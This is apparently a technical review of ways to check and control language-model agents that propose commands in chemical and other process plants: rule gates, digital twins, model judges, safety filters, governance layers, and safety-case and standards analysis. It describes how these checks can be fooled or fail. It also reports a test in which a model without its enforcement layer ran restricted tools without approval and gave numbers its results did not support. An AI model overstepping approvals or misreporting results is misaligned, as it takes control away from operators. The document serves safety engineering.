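| T0 | The record is complete and well formed | An attempt to bypass a safety function |
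| T1 | The cited evidence is in a trusted log and suits the command | Emergency cooling requested without the required readings |
| T2 | The record names the relevant hazard | A feed cut with no hazard stated |
| T3 | Authority, operating mode, procedure steps, confidence and reversibility | A setpoint change that skips a step of the procedure |
| T4 (optional) | A simulation of the next 30 minutes | An action that would take the pressure past its trip limit |

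An action has to pass every check, so strong evidence cannot make up for missing authority. Evidence comes from a trusted log of readings, alarms and pump states that software collects from the plant. The model's own diagnosis does not count, so a confident hallucination cannot justify an action. Riskier commands need more support. For example, to open the valve that vents gas from the reactor, the model must cite pressure readings and supply a recovery plan.

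The first four gates run quickly and need no simulation, but they check only the case made for an action, not what the action will do. An agent could cite the right level reading, list the right procedure steps and still lower the setpoint on a leaking drum. The rules also cover only what engineers thought to write down. Vyas and Mercangöz gave the gates deliberately improper proposals in 20 cases, and the gates blocked 12. Misra and colleagues warn that their framework is not a safety certificate.

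### Trial on a digital twin

With a digital twin, the software can test a proposed action before anyone applies it to the plant. The twin copies the plant's current state, including the fault, applies the action and simulates what happens next, much faster than real time. It also runs once with no action, for comparison.

In Vyas and Mercangöz's version, the run covers 30 minutes. The software accepts an action outright if the simulated plant returns to normal and stays there for at least two minutes, without crossing a trip limit or raising a new serious alarm. If no proposed action meets these conditions, the software picks the least bad one, ranking actions that avoid a trip above those that do not, and a late trip above an early one. It sends that action to the plant only if the simulated result is better than doing nothing.

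Gate T4 of ADMIT uses the same kind of simulation but a different test. It measures how much room is left before a limit:

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

Here s is the current value, s₀ the normal value and L the trip limit. The column's pressure is normally 1.0 bar and its trip limit is 1.35 bar, so at 1.14 bar the margin m is 0.6. The software takes the smallest margin across all the variables it monitors. It refuses any action that would cross a limit or make the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action.

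The difference matters when the plant is going to trip anyway. Suppose cutting the feed would delay a trip by ten minutes, long enough for someone to reach the cooling-water supply. The twin would send that command because it is better than doing nothing. Gate T4 would block it if the delayed trip still fell within the 30 minutes, because the plant would still cross a limit. Both decisions come from the same simulation, and an owner has to choose between them in advance.

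### A second language model as judge

A cheaper option is to have a language model review the proposal. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment, the reviewer was a second call to the same model. It received the plant data, the diagnosis, the proposed commands and a set of written criteria. The criteria were that the action should address the suspected fault, move the process in the right direction, stay away from trip limits and be in proportion to the problem.

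A judge model doesn't require anyone to build a simulator or write a rulebook, but it does not calculate what the action would do. It may also repeat the error it is supposed to find. For example, a judge built on Qwen 3.8 would probably have approved an action based on the wrong diagnosis that that model kept giving in Kim's test.

### A safety filter

Rules, twins and judges mostly accept or refuse an action. A safety filter changes it, and by as little as possible. Du and Chan describe the usual mathematical form, which control engineers call a control barrier function. The engineers first define a quantity h(x), calculated from the plant's state x, that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows an action u only if

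ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h would change under the action. On the right, α is a function that is zero at the edge and grows with distance from it. In words, the plant may approach the edge quickly when it is far away, but only slowly when it is near, and at the edge it may not go any further. Among all the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the proposal:

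u = the permitted action with the smallest ‖u − u_proposed‖²

The reflux drum is a simple example, though the numbers here are invented. Liquid flows in at 2.0 kilomoles a minute (a kilomole is a chemist's unit of quantity), and the owner wants at least 12 kilomoles in the drum at all times, so h is the amount in the drum minus 12. The engineers choose α(h) = 0.1h, so the drum may lose at most a tenth of the liquid above the minimum each minute. The assistant proposes an outflow of 2.5 kilomoles a minute.

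| Liquid in the drum | Spare liquid h | Fastest permitted fall, per minute | Largest permitted outflow | What the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.5, unchanged |
| 14 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the drum is full enough, the filter passes the assistant's request unchanged. As the drum empties, the filter reduces the same request by more and more, until outflow equals inflow and the level stops falling. If the equations and readings are right, the filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep the level from dropping below 12.

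The leak in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation would drain about another 1.7 kilomoles a minute. A filter whose equations omit the leak would, working as designed, still allow an outflow of 2.0 when the drum's contents reached 12. They would then fall below the real trip limit of 10.59 in less than a minute.

These filters suit actions that set a quantity, such as a flow or a valve position. They are less useful for choosing between separate options, because no action is "nearest" to starting the wrong pump. For such cases, Du and Chan mention monitors that translate an owner's constraints into formal logic and veto any action that breaks one.

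### How much the checks add

Vyas and Mercangöz compared rules, a twin and a judge on the same faults, but not a filter. Their simulated plant makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour from isopropanol. They altered the chemistry so that the reaction could run in liquid, and no real plant matches the simulation. Five of the plant's pumps have a spare. The plant also has 11 safety functions that monitor for dangerous values, and six of these functions stop the plant.

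They wrote 20 fault scenarios, half with one fault and half with two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a heater stuck on high, a biased pressure sensor, a leaking drum and a failed condenser. If a fault would have tripped an unattended plant, the simulation repaired it no sooner than ten minutes after the trip would have occurred. An agent therefore had to keep the plant running until the repair and through the recovery. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

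Four small language models, released between 2023 and 2025, proposed the actions. In the first arrangement, a model decided on an action when an alarm or a persistent abnormal reading appeared, and decided again only if a new serious alarm or pump failure followed. In the second, which Vyas and Mercangöz tried only with GPT-5 nano, the model could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

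| Model | No check | Model as judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules (T0–T3) | Rules and simulation (T0–T4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

For the three stronger models, nearly all of the reduction in stops came from having an agent at all. Each model cut the stops from 18 to 7 with no check beyond whether the command could run. The paper's summary reports between 5 and 8 stops for these models in set-ups with a further check, and the average across those 12 set-ups was 6.8. Fixed rules led to two fewer stops for GPT-5 nano and one more for Qwen3, but Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of that size may be chance.

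The number 7 appears so often because most set-ups lost the same seven scenarios, four with the failed condenser and three with the leaking drum. None of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz tried could save any of the four condenser cases, so checking those actions first could not have rescued the plant, and the best available choice was to call for help.

Fixed rules cut the number of stops with Llama, the weakest model, from 13 to 7. This looks like the strongest evidence for such rules, but refusing bad actions can't explain all of the improvement. When a single pump failed, Llama with no check did nothing in all four scenarios. With the rules in place, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes of the fault, which a rule that only refuses actions could not have caused. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the ADMIT record and reading the reasons for each refusal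 guided the model towards a usable command. For a weak model, filling in the record may therefore have helped more than blocking bad actions, though the planning stage may also have differed between set-ups.

Using Llama as its own judge raised the number of stops from 13 to 15. When GPT-5 nano decided repeatedly, the judge raised the number from 9 to 11. The judge approved some actions that led to trips and refused others that could have helped. For the three stronger models in the other arrangement, it made almost no difference. An owner would gain little from paying for the extra model call, at least with models this small. A stronger model, or a judge from a different developer, might do better, but this experiment did not test either.

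The twin and the rules helped most clearly when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening, cutting its stops from 9 to 5. A model that makes more decisions has more chances to do damage. In one scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity. The unchecked agent cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint repeatedly, until it drained the reflux drum and tripped the plant at about 237 minutes, after the vent was working again. When the twin chose the action, the plant kept running.

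However, the twin accepted the model's first proposal as a full recovery in only 3% of its decisions, so much of the benefit came from later attempts and from the rule for picking the least bad plan. Giving the model more information did not replace the twin's checks. In follow-up trials on six failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini received descriptions of the control loops and an operating manual, but in several trials both still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining.

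Vyas and Mercangöz also estimate a loss of about $399,000 without agents, of which the best set-up recovered $265,000. About 90% of that loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the dollar figures mostly reflect the number of stops.

### A perfect twin and a stopped clock

The experiment favoured the twin because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant, with the same equations, true state and fault. A real twin has to estimate all of these from sensors. It would not include the drum's leak of 100 kilomoles an hour until somebody or something had diagnosed it, and an assistant that has misdiagnosed the fault may simulate the wrong one.

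The simulated plant also paused while the software was deciding, so the software never acted on out-of-date information, as it could in a running plant. With GPT-5 nano, an average decision took 8 seconds with no check, 28 with fixed rules and 118 with the twin. With Mistral 7B on a local computer, an average decision with the twin took 405 seconds. When the reflux pump fails, the plant trips after 6.9 minutes, or 414 seconds. The Mistral set-up would therefore leave nine seconds to notice the fault and for the spare pump to take effect.

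Faster computers and simplified simulations would shorten the wait. But the checks could rank differently if the time they take were counted, because slower checks would leave less time to act. An owner could find out by repeating the test while the plant's state keeps changing, and with a digital twin that is deliberately slightly inaccurate.

### Rules that the model cannot bypass

The owner can control an assistant more tightly if it only analyses data. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for grid operators built around a simulation of the Greek transmission network. Software between the language model and the simulation allows only approved tools to run, limits the number of steps in each request, and requires an operator's approval for certain tools. It also ensures that every figure the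 operator sees comes from the software rather than the language model.

Under the last rule, the software gives the model each result with a tag such as "F1", and the model writes the tag where the number should go. The software then replaces the tag with the value, its unit, its time and the variable's name. If the model types a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows the calculated results instead. Here the model never copies numbers, whereas Rojas and colleagues' method checks afterwards whether a model copied them correctly.

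Mylonas and colleagues tested the system on 118 tasks, including fourteen attacks and many requests with missing data or broken services. The four rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer and kept the same model, the model ran restricted tools without approval in all 45 runs that required approval, and only 39% of its answers had numbers that the results supported. The unapproved tool use was almost certain, since nothing was left to ask for approval, but it confirms that the model would not have stopped by itself. Enforcing the rules took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with about two seconds for the whole answer.

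However, the restricted tools only simulated the loss of a line or started a forecast, and none could open a circuit breaker. A program also stood in for the operator and approved the requests. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model requested a study of one line when the user had named two. Those runs still followed the approval rule, but an operator who approved the request without reading it would have allowed the wrong study.

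The approvals also stay valid for up to 300 seconds, which is harmless when the action is a simulation. If the same delay applied to a command for the failing condenser, the reflux drum could lose more than a third of its usable drop between proposal and approval. A control room version would need to recheck the plant's state at the moment of approval.

The remaining errors are harder to catch by rule. In 11 of 310 ordinary requests (3.5%), the model in the main test fetched the wrong data: solar power instead of wind, the hour next to the one the user wanted, or a forecast of generation instead of demand. Every figure was genuine, and the software labelled it correctly. An operator could spot the mistake by reading the label, but might miss it, especially if the number looked reasonable. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether people notice such mistakes in a simulated control room.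 They also propose a fixed list of easily confused sources, which would make the software ask a question before fetching either one.

### What happens after a refusal

When a check rejects an action, the software usually gives the model the reason and lets it try again. It also needs a rule for when the attempts run out, which is easy to get wrong. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) tested an early agent design on a simulated unit that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth. Their text describes a safety system that takes over after a set number of failed attempts, but their printed algorithm instead sends the rejected action to the plant at that point and labels this step "fallback".

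Gill and colleagues tested the agents in a simulation, where the error had no consequences. The only fault was a clogged pipe, and the correct response was to increase pump power. The agents did fairly well, getting 12 to 15 of the 15 expected actions right, depending on the model and on how the prompt described the plant. Plain-text descriptions worked best. With descriptions in simulation code, both models got 12 right and needed more retries.

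Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used a larger version on the same mixing unit and on a cooled chemical reactor. One model call chose a route back to normal operation, and another turned it into commands. A simulator then ran the commands, and ordinary software checked the outcome against the plant's limits. If no acceptable plan appeared in time, control passed to the safety system.

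For the mixing unit, Vyas and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. These totals probably include ten runs per model with no fault, because the five listed faults account for only 50 runs per model, with 50 successes for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 for GPT-4o-mini. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30.

When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan in all ten runs, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini found one in only four runs, each time on the first attempt. In the other six, it kept proposing settings that failed the simulation until it reached the retry limit. Feedback helps a model correct a slip, but a model that misunderstands the fault may use up the available time on variations of the same mistake. Vyas and colleagues counted a run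 as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the plant kept operating, so the 23 successes in 30 runs measure how often the model was useful, not how often the reactor was safe.

These tests also started from an easier position than an operator does, because the monitoring software had already named the fault and the simulator contained every fault in the test. Vyas and colleagues point out that a twin can't test an action against a fault that nobody has modelled.

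### Preventing a breach in a forecast

A check can look effective because of how researchers count its successes. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, used a numerical forecasting model called TimesFM to check a language model's proposals for lowering the water in a treatment plant's tank. The data came from a Singapore testbed. In 15 trials, Gopali and colleagues added a false rise to the level readings. If the forecast then went above 1,000 millimetres, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. The software subtracted the drained water from the forecast,

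new level = forecast level + rate × time drained

with the rate as a negative number, and chose the proposal with the lowest peak.

By this measure, the system prevented a breach in 5 of 15 trials. The same arrangement prevented a breach in 4 trials with an LSTM, an older type of forecasting model, and in 2 with a TCN, another older type. The one-trial lead over the LSTM is no real evidence that one is better.

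The count is also hard to interpret because each system's success was measured against its own forecast. TimesFM predicted a breach in 8 trials, and its system brought the forecast below the limit in 5. The LSTM predicted a breach in 4, and its system prevented all 4. In the tenth trial, TimesFM forecast a peak of 1,119 millimetres and the LSTM 957, so only the TimesFM system had a breach to prevent. A model that forecasts too high therefore gives its system more chances to succeed. No plant or simulator showed how the water level would have changed, and the straight-line formula leaves out slow valves and changes in the inflow, as Gopali and colleagues acknowledge.

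Gopali and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, but they do not report how often. The forecast check would catch this mistake, and so would a much simpler rule, also in their software, that forbids a positive rate. For mistakes of this kind, a one-line rule is faster than a forecast and easier to inspect.

### Wrong readings, missing rules and good actions refused

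All of these checks depend on measurements. If an attacker falsifies the drum's readings consistently, a twin that starts from them will simulate a steady drum and approve an action that empties the real one. The false readings will also satisfy a rule that requires evidence from the trusted log, because the log records what the sensors reported. A faulty sensor can cause the same errors. Like a safety instrumented system, a check can withstand false readings only if some of its data arrive by a separate route.

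Engineers can allow for errors by making the check more cautious. Vyas and colleagues suggest testing an action against a range of possible conditions instead of a single estimate. In the filter example, suppose the inflow could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.0 kilomoles a minute. The filter must use 1.6 to be safe in every case. With 20 kilomoles in the drum, the largest permitted outflow then falls from 2.8 to 2.4, so the filter reduces the assistant's proposal of 2.5, which it previously passed unchanged. If the true inflow is 2.0, the filter has changed an action that was already safe. The less an owner trusts the readings or the twin, the more often this will happen.

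Missing rules cause the opposite error. If the owner wrote the rulebook before adding a bypass pipe, it will not forbid an action that is dangerous only when the bypass is open. Neither the twin nor the filter will catch that action unless someone has updated them, so each change to the plant means updating the checks and testing them again.

A check can refuse a proposed action for reasons that have little to do with danger. In Vyas and Mercangöz's main tests, the ADMIT gates often refused a proposal because its record left out a procedure step, listed the steps in the wrong order or cited evidence that was not in the log. Some of those actions may have been harmful, but errors in the record do not show that they were. An owner therefore learns little about whether a check works by counting its refusals. Vyas and Mercangöz recommend judging a check by what happens to the plant.

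After four failed attempts, the judge and the ADMIT gates sent no new command. Doing nothing ended in a plant stop in 18 of the 20 scenarios, though engineers often treat it as the safe choice. The safety functions would prevent the worst outcome, but with a shutdown that the refused action might have avoided. If an operator is present, the software should display the refused action, the rule or simulation result that blocked it and the time left before a trip. An operator may be able to resolve a missing procedure step in seconds by looking at the plant.

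## Counting the assistant and its operator in a safety case

Before a hazardous plant can run, its owner has to show that serious accidents will be rare enough. Engineers call the written argument and evidence for this a safety case. As part of it, they calculate how often something will go wrong and how often each safeguard will fail to stop it. The calculation already includes operators, so an assistant that changes how well they respond also changes the correct result, even if no one recalculates it.

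### Multiplying the layers

Many process companies use a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers pick one accident, such as a fire after a column bursts, and one initiating event that could lead to it, such as a loss of cooling water. They list the safeguards, or layers, that could stop the accident and estimate the probability that each will fail when the plant needs it. The accident happens only if every layer fails:

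accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f is the number of initiating events a year and each p is a layer's failure probability. If the result is above the owner's limit for accidents of that severity, the owner has to add or improve a layer.

Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduced a worked example from a 2000 draft of IEC 61511, the international safety standard for the process industries. The example closely resembles the condenser fault. A reactor's condenser loses its cooling water, the pressure rises, and a plastic column may burst and release flammable vapour. Staff know of one such loss of cooling in 15 years, which the engineers round up to one in 10 years as a precaution. They credit each of four safeguards with a tenfold reduction in risk: control of ignition sources, a control loop that shuts off the steam, an operator who responds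 to an alarm, and restricted access to the area. They credit a relief valve with a hundredfold reduction. Multiplying the initial frequency by these reductions gives one event in ten million years.

Nobody can check a figure like that against experience. The figure depends on the multiplication, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Under the draft, a safeguard therefore counts as an independent protection layer only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold, addresses the particular hazard, does not rely on the other layers, and can be tested regularly. The alarm in the example qualifies because it runs on a different controller from the steam loop. An assistant that read both controllers and gave the operator a single explanation would partly undo that separation.

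### What an operator's response is worth

The usual failure probability for an operator responding to an alarm is 0.1, or one failure in ten. This figure appears in both Frederickson's annex and *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE considers 0.01 the best that an owner can achieve, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The annex also gives 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, but 0.5 to 1.0 for a person who is, and at 1.0 the operator adds no protection.

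When an owner claims this credit for a safety-related alarm, HSE expects the alarm to be independent of the process control system and to stay on view while it is active. The operator needs training in a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and the owner has to state and verify the operator's workload. A language model's answer may be long, and it can change when the operator repeats the question. The owner can therefore claim credit for the written response but not for the assistant's advice. To keep the credit, the owner should make sure that the alarm and its procedure still work without the assistant.

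HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the person and the valve or pump that the person operates as one function. If the owner claims that this function reduces risk by more than the usual factor of ten, all of it counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet IEC 61511. An owner who claimed that an assistant had halved the operator's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.05 would exceed that limit. The assistant would then arguably be part of a safety system, and if so the owner would have to prove that it meets the standard.

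The time the operator has to respond also matters. The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, analysed a plant in which operators must switch storage spheres before the one in use runs low. It gave no credit to the ordinary low-level alarm, because that alarm was "part of the cause" if the operator had already misjudged the level. It accepted a second alarm, from the safety system's own level transmitter, as a possible protection layer. The operator had more than 60 minutes to respond to that alarm, compared with about 13 minutes in the condenser case.

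Companies do not always follow these rules. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes errors in the calculations that British fuel sites submitted after the December 2005 Buncefield explosion, which began with an overfilled petrol tank. Some sites assumed that an operator fails only once in a thousand times, a rate that HSE's specialists consider very low without strong evidence. One engineer did not know where the company's error figures came from, only that it had always used them. None of the sites listed a human factors specialist on the team. Owners who struggle to justify a failure rate for an operator alone will find it harder to justify one for an operator with an assistant.

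### The calculation with an assistant

Suppose cooling fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond properly one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred. An accident would then occur once in 10,000 years. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
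| No assistant | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| The assistant halves the operator's failures | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 20,000 years |
| Misleading advice triples the operator's failures | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 | 3,300 years |
| The assistant also starts one upset in ten years, and the operator responds as well as before | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 5,000 years |
| The same, but the operator never catches an upset that the assistant started | (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) × 0.01 | 900 years |

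A real assistant will help in some upsets and mislead in others. If w is the share of upsets in which its advice is wrong, the operator's overall failure probability is

p = (1 − w) × p(advice right) + w × p(advice wrong)

Suppose the operator fails 5% of the time with right advice and 60% of the time with wrong advice. If 2% of the advice is wrong, p is 0.061 and the plant has an accident about once in 16,000 years, a clear improvement. If 9% is wrong, the assistant no longer helps. If 25% is wrong, the plant has an accident once in 5,300 years, which is worse than with no assistant. Kim's models were wrong in about 23% of cases even with a specialist tool's diagnosis to help them, though those cases were not real upsets with an operator present. An owner most needs to measure the 60% figure, because it depends on how well operators detect wrong advice.

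There is little evidence for the favourable case. In the formaldehyde experiment, an AI recommender made people respond faster but did not significantly reduce the share who lost control of a fault. A faster response changes this calculation only if it turns a failure into a success.

The assumption that an assistant starts one upset in ten years is close to what regulators assume about ordinary automation. HSE does not let an owner claim that a control system outside the safety system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. If the same limit applied to an agent that changes setpoints, the owner would have to assume that the agent causes an upset about as often as the cooling water fails.

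The last row of the table may then apply. An operator who approved the change that started the upset already believes the change was correct, and may still believe so when the alarms begin. Chambers and Pearson apply the same reasoning to equipment. If a tank gauge's failure starts the overfilling, the owner cannot take credit for the gauge's own high-level alarm.

These losses have a price. An owner whose limit is one accident in 10,000 years, and whose operators fail three times as often because of misleading advice, needs a safety system with a failure probability of

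0.0001 / (0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0033

The system would have to fail no more than once in 300 demands instead of once in 100. That may mean extra sensors and valves and more frequent testing, which the owner should weigh against whatever the assistant saves.

### When the operator and the assistant share a sensor

Suppose now that the assistant also alerts a supervisor, who can shut off the steam separately, and that the owner counts this as an extra layer with a failure probability of 0.1. Multiplying again gives one accident in 100,000 years. But the operator and the assistant both read the same level sensor, which is false in 5% of upsets, and when it is false both layers fail. Their other failures are unrelated. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but the probability that both fail together is

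0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.053

The owner assumed 0.01. The true figure is one accident in about 19,000 years, and most of the protection claimed on paper does not exist.

Improving the model hardly helps. An assistant that made no mistakes of its own would still fail whenever the sensor gave a false reading, and the plant would have an accident once in 20,000 years. An assistant that missed four upsets in ten, but had its own reliable sensor and no other link to the operator's failures, would reduce that to once in 25,000 years. In this case, failing independently of the operator matters more than making few mistakes. If the safety instrumented system also used the false sensor, all three layers would fail together, and the plant could expect an accident at least once in 200 years.

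Layers can share more than sensors. Chambers and Pearson give the examples of a valve that must close for either of two layers to work, and a supposedly independent alarm that goes to the operator who is already watching the tank fill. IEC 61511 allows a shared part if it is far more reliable than everything else in the layers, but Chambers and Pearson warn that this is hard to demonstrate. Demonstrating it would be especially hard for a language model, because a wrong explanation can mislead everyone who reads it.

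Two people in a control room do not automatically count as two layers either. The usual methods of estimating human error start with a fixed probability for one person doing one task and adjust it for conditions such as stress. *TEAM-SimHRA* criticises them for leaving out how crew members influence each other. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misunderstood the reactor's condition in the same way for about 138 minutes, despite contrary evidence. If the supervisor in the example learns about the upset from the assistant's summary, there is little justification for giving the supervisor a second factor of 0.1.

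### Finding unsafe advice when nothing has broken

A layer calculation treats a safeguard as either working or failed. An assistant can do harm while its software, network and sensors are all working normally, for instance by giving good advice too late. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits such cases better. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the process and what information comes back. For each control action, they then ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too early or continue it too long.

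Advice is not a command, but it works as a control action if the operator follows it. For the failing condenser, an analysis might have these entries:

| Unsafe control action | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Advice missing | The assistant explains the high pressure and does not mention that the reflux drum is draining | Software adds every active high-priority alarm to the answer |
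| Advice wrong | The assistant recommends more reflux while the drum level is falling | Software blocks this recommendation when the level is low or falling |
| Advice late | A sound recommendation to cut the feed appears too late to have any effect | Software withdraws advice once the time to act on it has passed |
| Advice followed too long | The assistant recommends high reflux while cooling is normal; cooling then fails, and the operator keeps the setting | The advice states when it stops applying, and an alarm sounds when that condition is met |

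The next step is to look for causes. In STPA, each controller, human or software, acts on its own model of the process, and control becomes unsafe when that model no longer matches the plant. The operator may keep the reflux high because the display does not show that the condenser has failed, or because the assistant's earlier explanation is still on the screen. The owner can fix either design problem without estimating a probability.

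STPA does not produce an accident frequency, so it cannot replace the layer calculation when an owner has to meet a numerical limit. It can, however, show which cases belong in the calculation. The first three entries could raise the operator's failure probability. The fourth could also start an upset or make one worse, and the owner might not have counted it.

### GAINE and what to test

An owner also needs evidence for the numbers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, July 2026) presents a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for choosing tests of language models in nuclear power. The framework, adapted from one for evaluating reactor control rooms, divides a system's life into four phases: design (which the paper's tables call "data"), development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, evaluators verify that developers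 have built the system correctly, validate that it works as intended, and benchmark it against alternatives or earlier versions. The table applies the framework's questions to an assistant for the distillation plant.

| Phase | Verification | Validation | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (data) | Do sensor labels and procedures match the plant? | Do the example cases resemble real upsets? | Are the data as complete as earlier sets? |
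| Development | Are the model and its training correct? | Does the model identify faults correctly? | Does it do better than the previous version or a competitor? |
| Deployment | Do the limits on its access hold? | Do operators handle real tasks well with it? | Does the whole system do better than the last release? |
| Monitoring | Do the limits still hold? | Does it still work for operators? | Has its performance drifted? |

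Each of the twelve cells has an automated method and one that needs people. Boring and colleagues consider people indispensable when software cannot score an answer objectively, when a plausible answer may hide a lack of knowledge, when faults appear only in certain circumstances, when a model takes over a task that humans used to do, and when someone has to certify a model for safety-critical use. An assistant for control room operators meets most of these conditions.

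Automated tests can be misleading on their own. Boring and colleagues cite evaluations of MIRACLE, a small language model for searching nuclear documents, in which automated scores did not always match how useful or trustworthy people found the system, but they give no figures.

Expert ratings of an assistant's written answers do not provide the probability of failure on demand that a layer of protection analysis needs. The layer consists of the operator, the assistant and the equipment together, so the test has to put operators through simulated upsets, with the assistant giving wrong advice in some of them.

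GAINE helps an owner choose which kinds of test to run, but it does not yet specify the tests or set pass marks. To be 95% confident that the operator and assistant fail less than one time in ten, an owner needs 29 representative upsets in a row without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If there is one failure, the total rises to 46. To show with the same confidence that they fail less than one time in a hundred, the owner needs 299 without a failure. At an hour each on a simulator, 29 upsets take less than four working days and 299 take more than seven weeks. The upsets have to cover different faults, crews and levels of stress, because repeating one easy fault 29 times would prove very little.

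### What the standards allow

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes both main functional safety standards. IEC 61508 is the general one, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's entry still showed it as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The "2026" version of IEC 61511 that IEC (2026) sells is a bundle of existing documents. Its main part dates from 2016, with a 2017 amendment, so the rules for chemical plants predate generative AI assistants.

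ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that IEC published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives more specific guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

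A component whose failures nobody can list is likely to be in class III. The report places deep learning models in class II or III, but does not classify language models specifically. It is hard to argue that a general-purpose assistant belongs in class II, because it can receive almost any question and give almost any answer. The argument for class II might be stronger for a small model that picks one of six diagnoses.

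What an owner can do with a class III component depends on its use:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Control room example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety function | An assistant on which a credited alarm response depends |
| B | Helps to develop a safety function | A model that drafts the logic for a trip |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An assistant whose bad advice causes more trips |
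| D | Outside it, with no effect on it | A model that summarises old shift reports on a separate network |

For class III, the report offers no adequate methods at levels A to C. At level D, existing safety methods apply because the separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. An assistant that advises operators during upsets does this, so keeping it off the control network does not by itself put it at level D.

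A technical report gives guidance and does not ban anything. The cautious way to apply it is to claim no benefit from the assistant, include the harm it could do, and show that conventional safety functions still keep the plant within its limit. The report also warns against relying on a person to make up for the AI. In its example, a driver who does not know about black ice on the road cannot see why an autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over.

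The next standards keep the same division. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the new IEC 61508 from the British standards body BSI, applies on its own to class I software and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It covers the hardware that runs class III software, but not the software itself. IEC describes the new requirements on AI and human factors as limited to the hazard and risk analysis, with references to guidance elsewhere.

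TS 22440 is unfinished. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the document as a draft in June. BSI reports that AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing it together. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the first part will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. For a language model, using a conventional safety function to protect people is the more realistic arrangement.

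Operators get a credit of 0.1, although nobody can list all the ways they fail either and even the figures for human error rest on weak data. This is some argument for crediting an assistant too, but industry has decades of experience with operators, can train and examine them, and limits their usual credit to a factor of ten. A tested assistant could conceivably get a similar limited credit. That would require evidence from working plants, which does not exist yet, and a way to keep that evidence valid when the supplier changes the model.

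### After the model changes

Unlike a relief valve, an assistant can change overnight after passing its test. For levels A to C, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows learning only during development, because a system that keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. An assistant with a fixed model meets that condition only in part if it saves notes on past upsets and consults them later, because its answers will change even though nobody has retrained the model.

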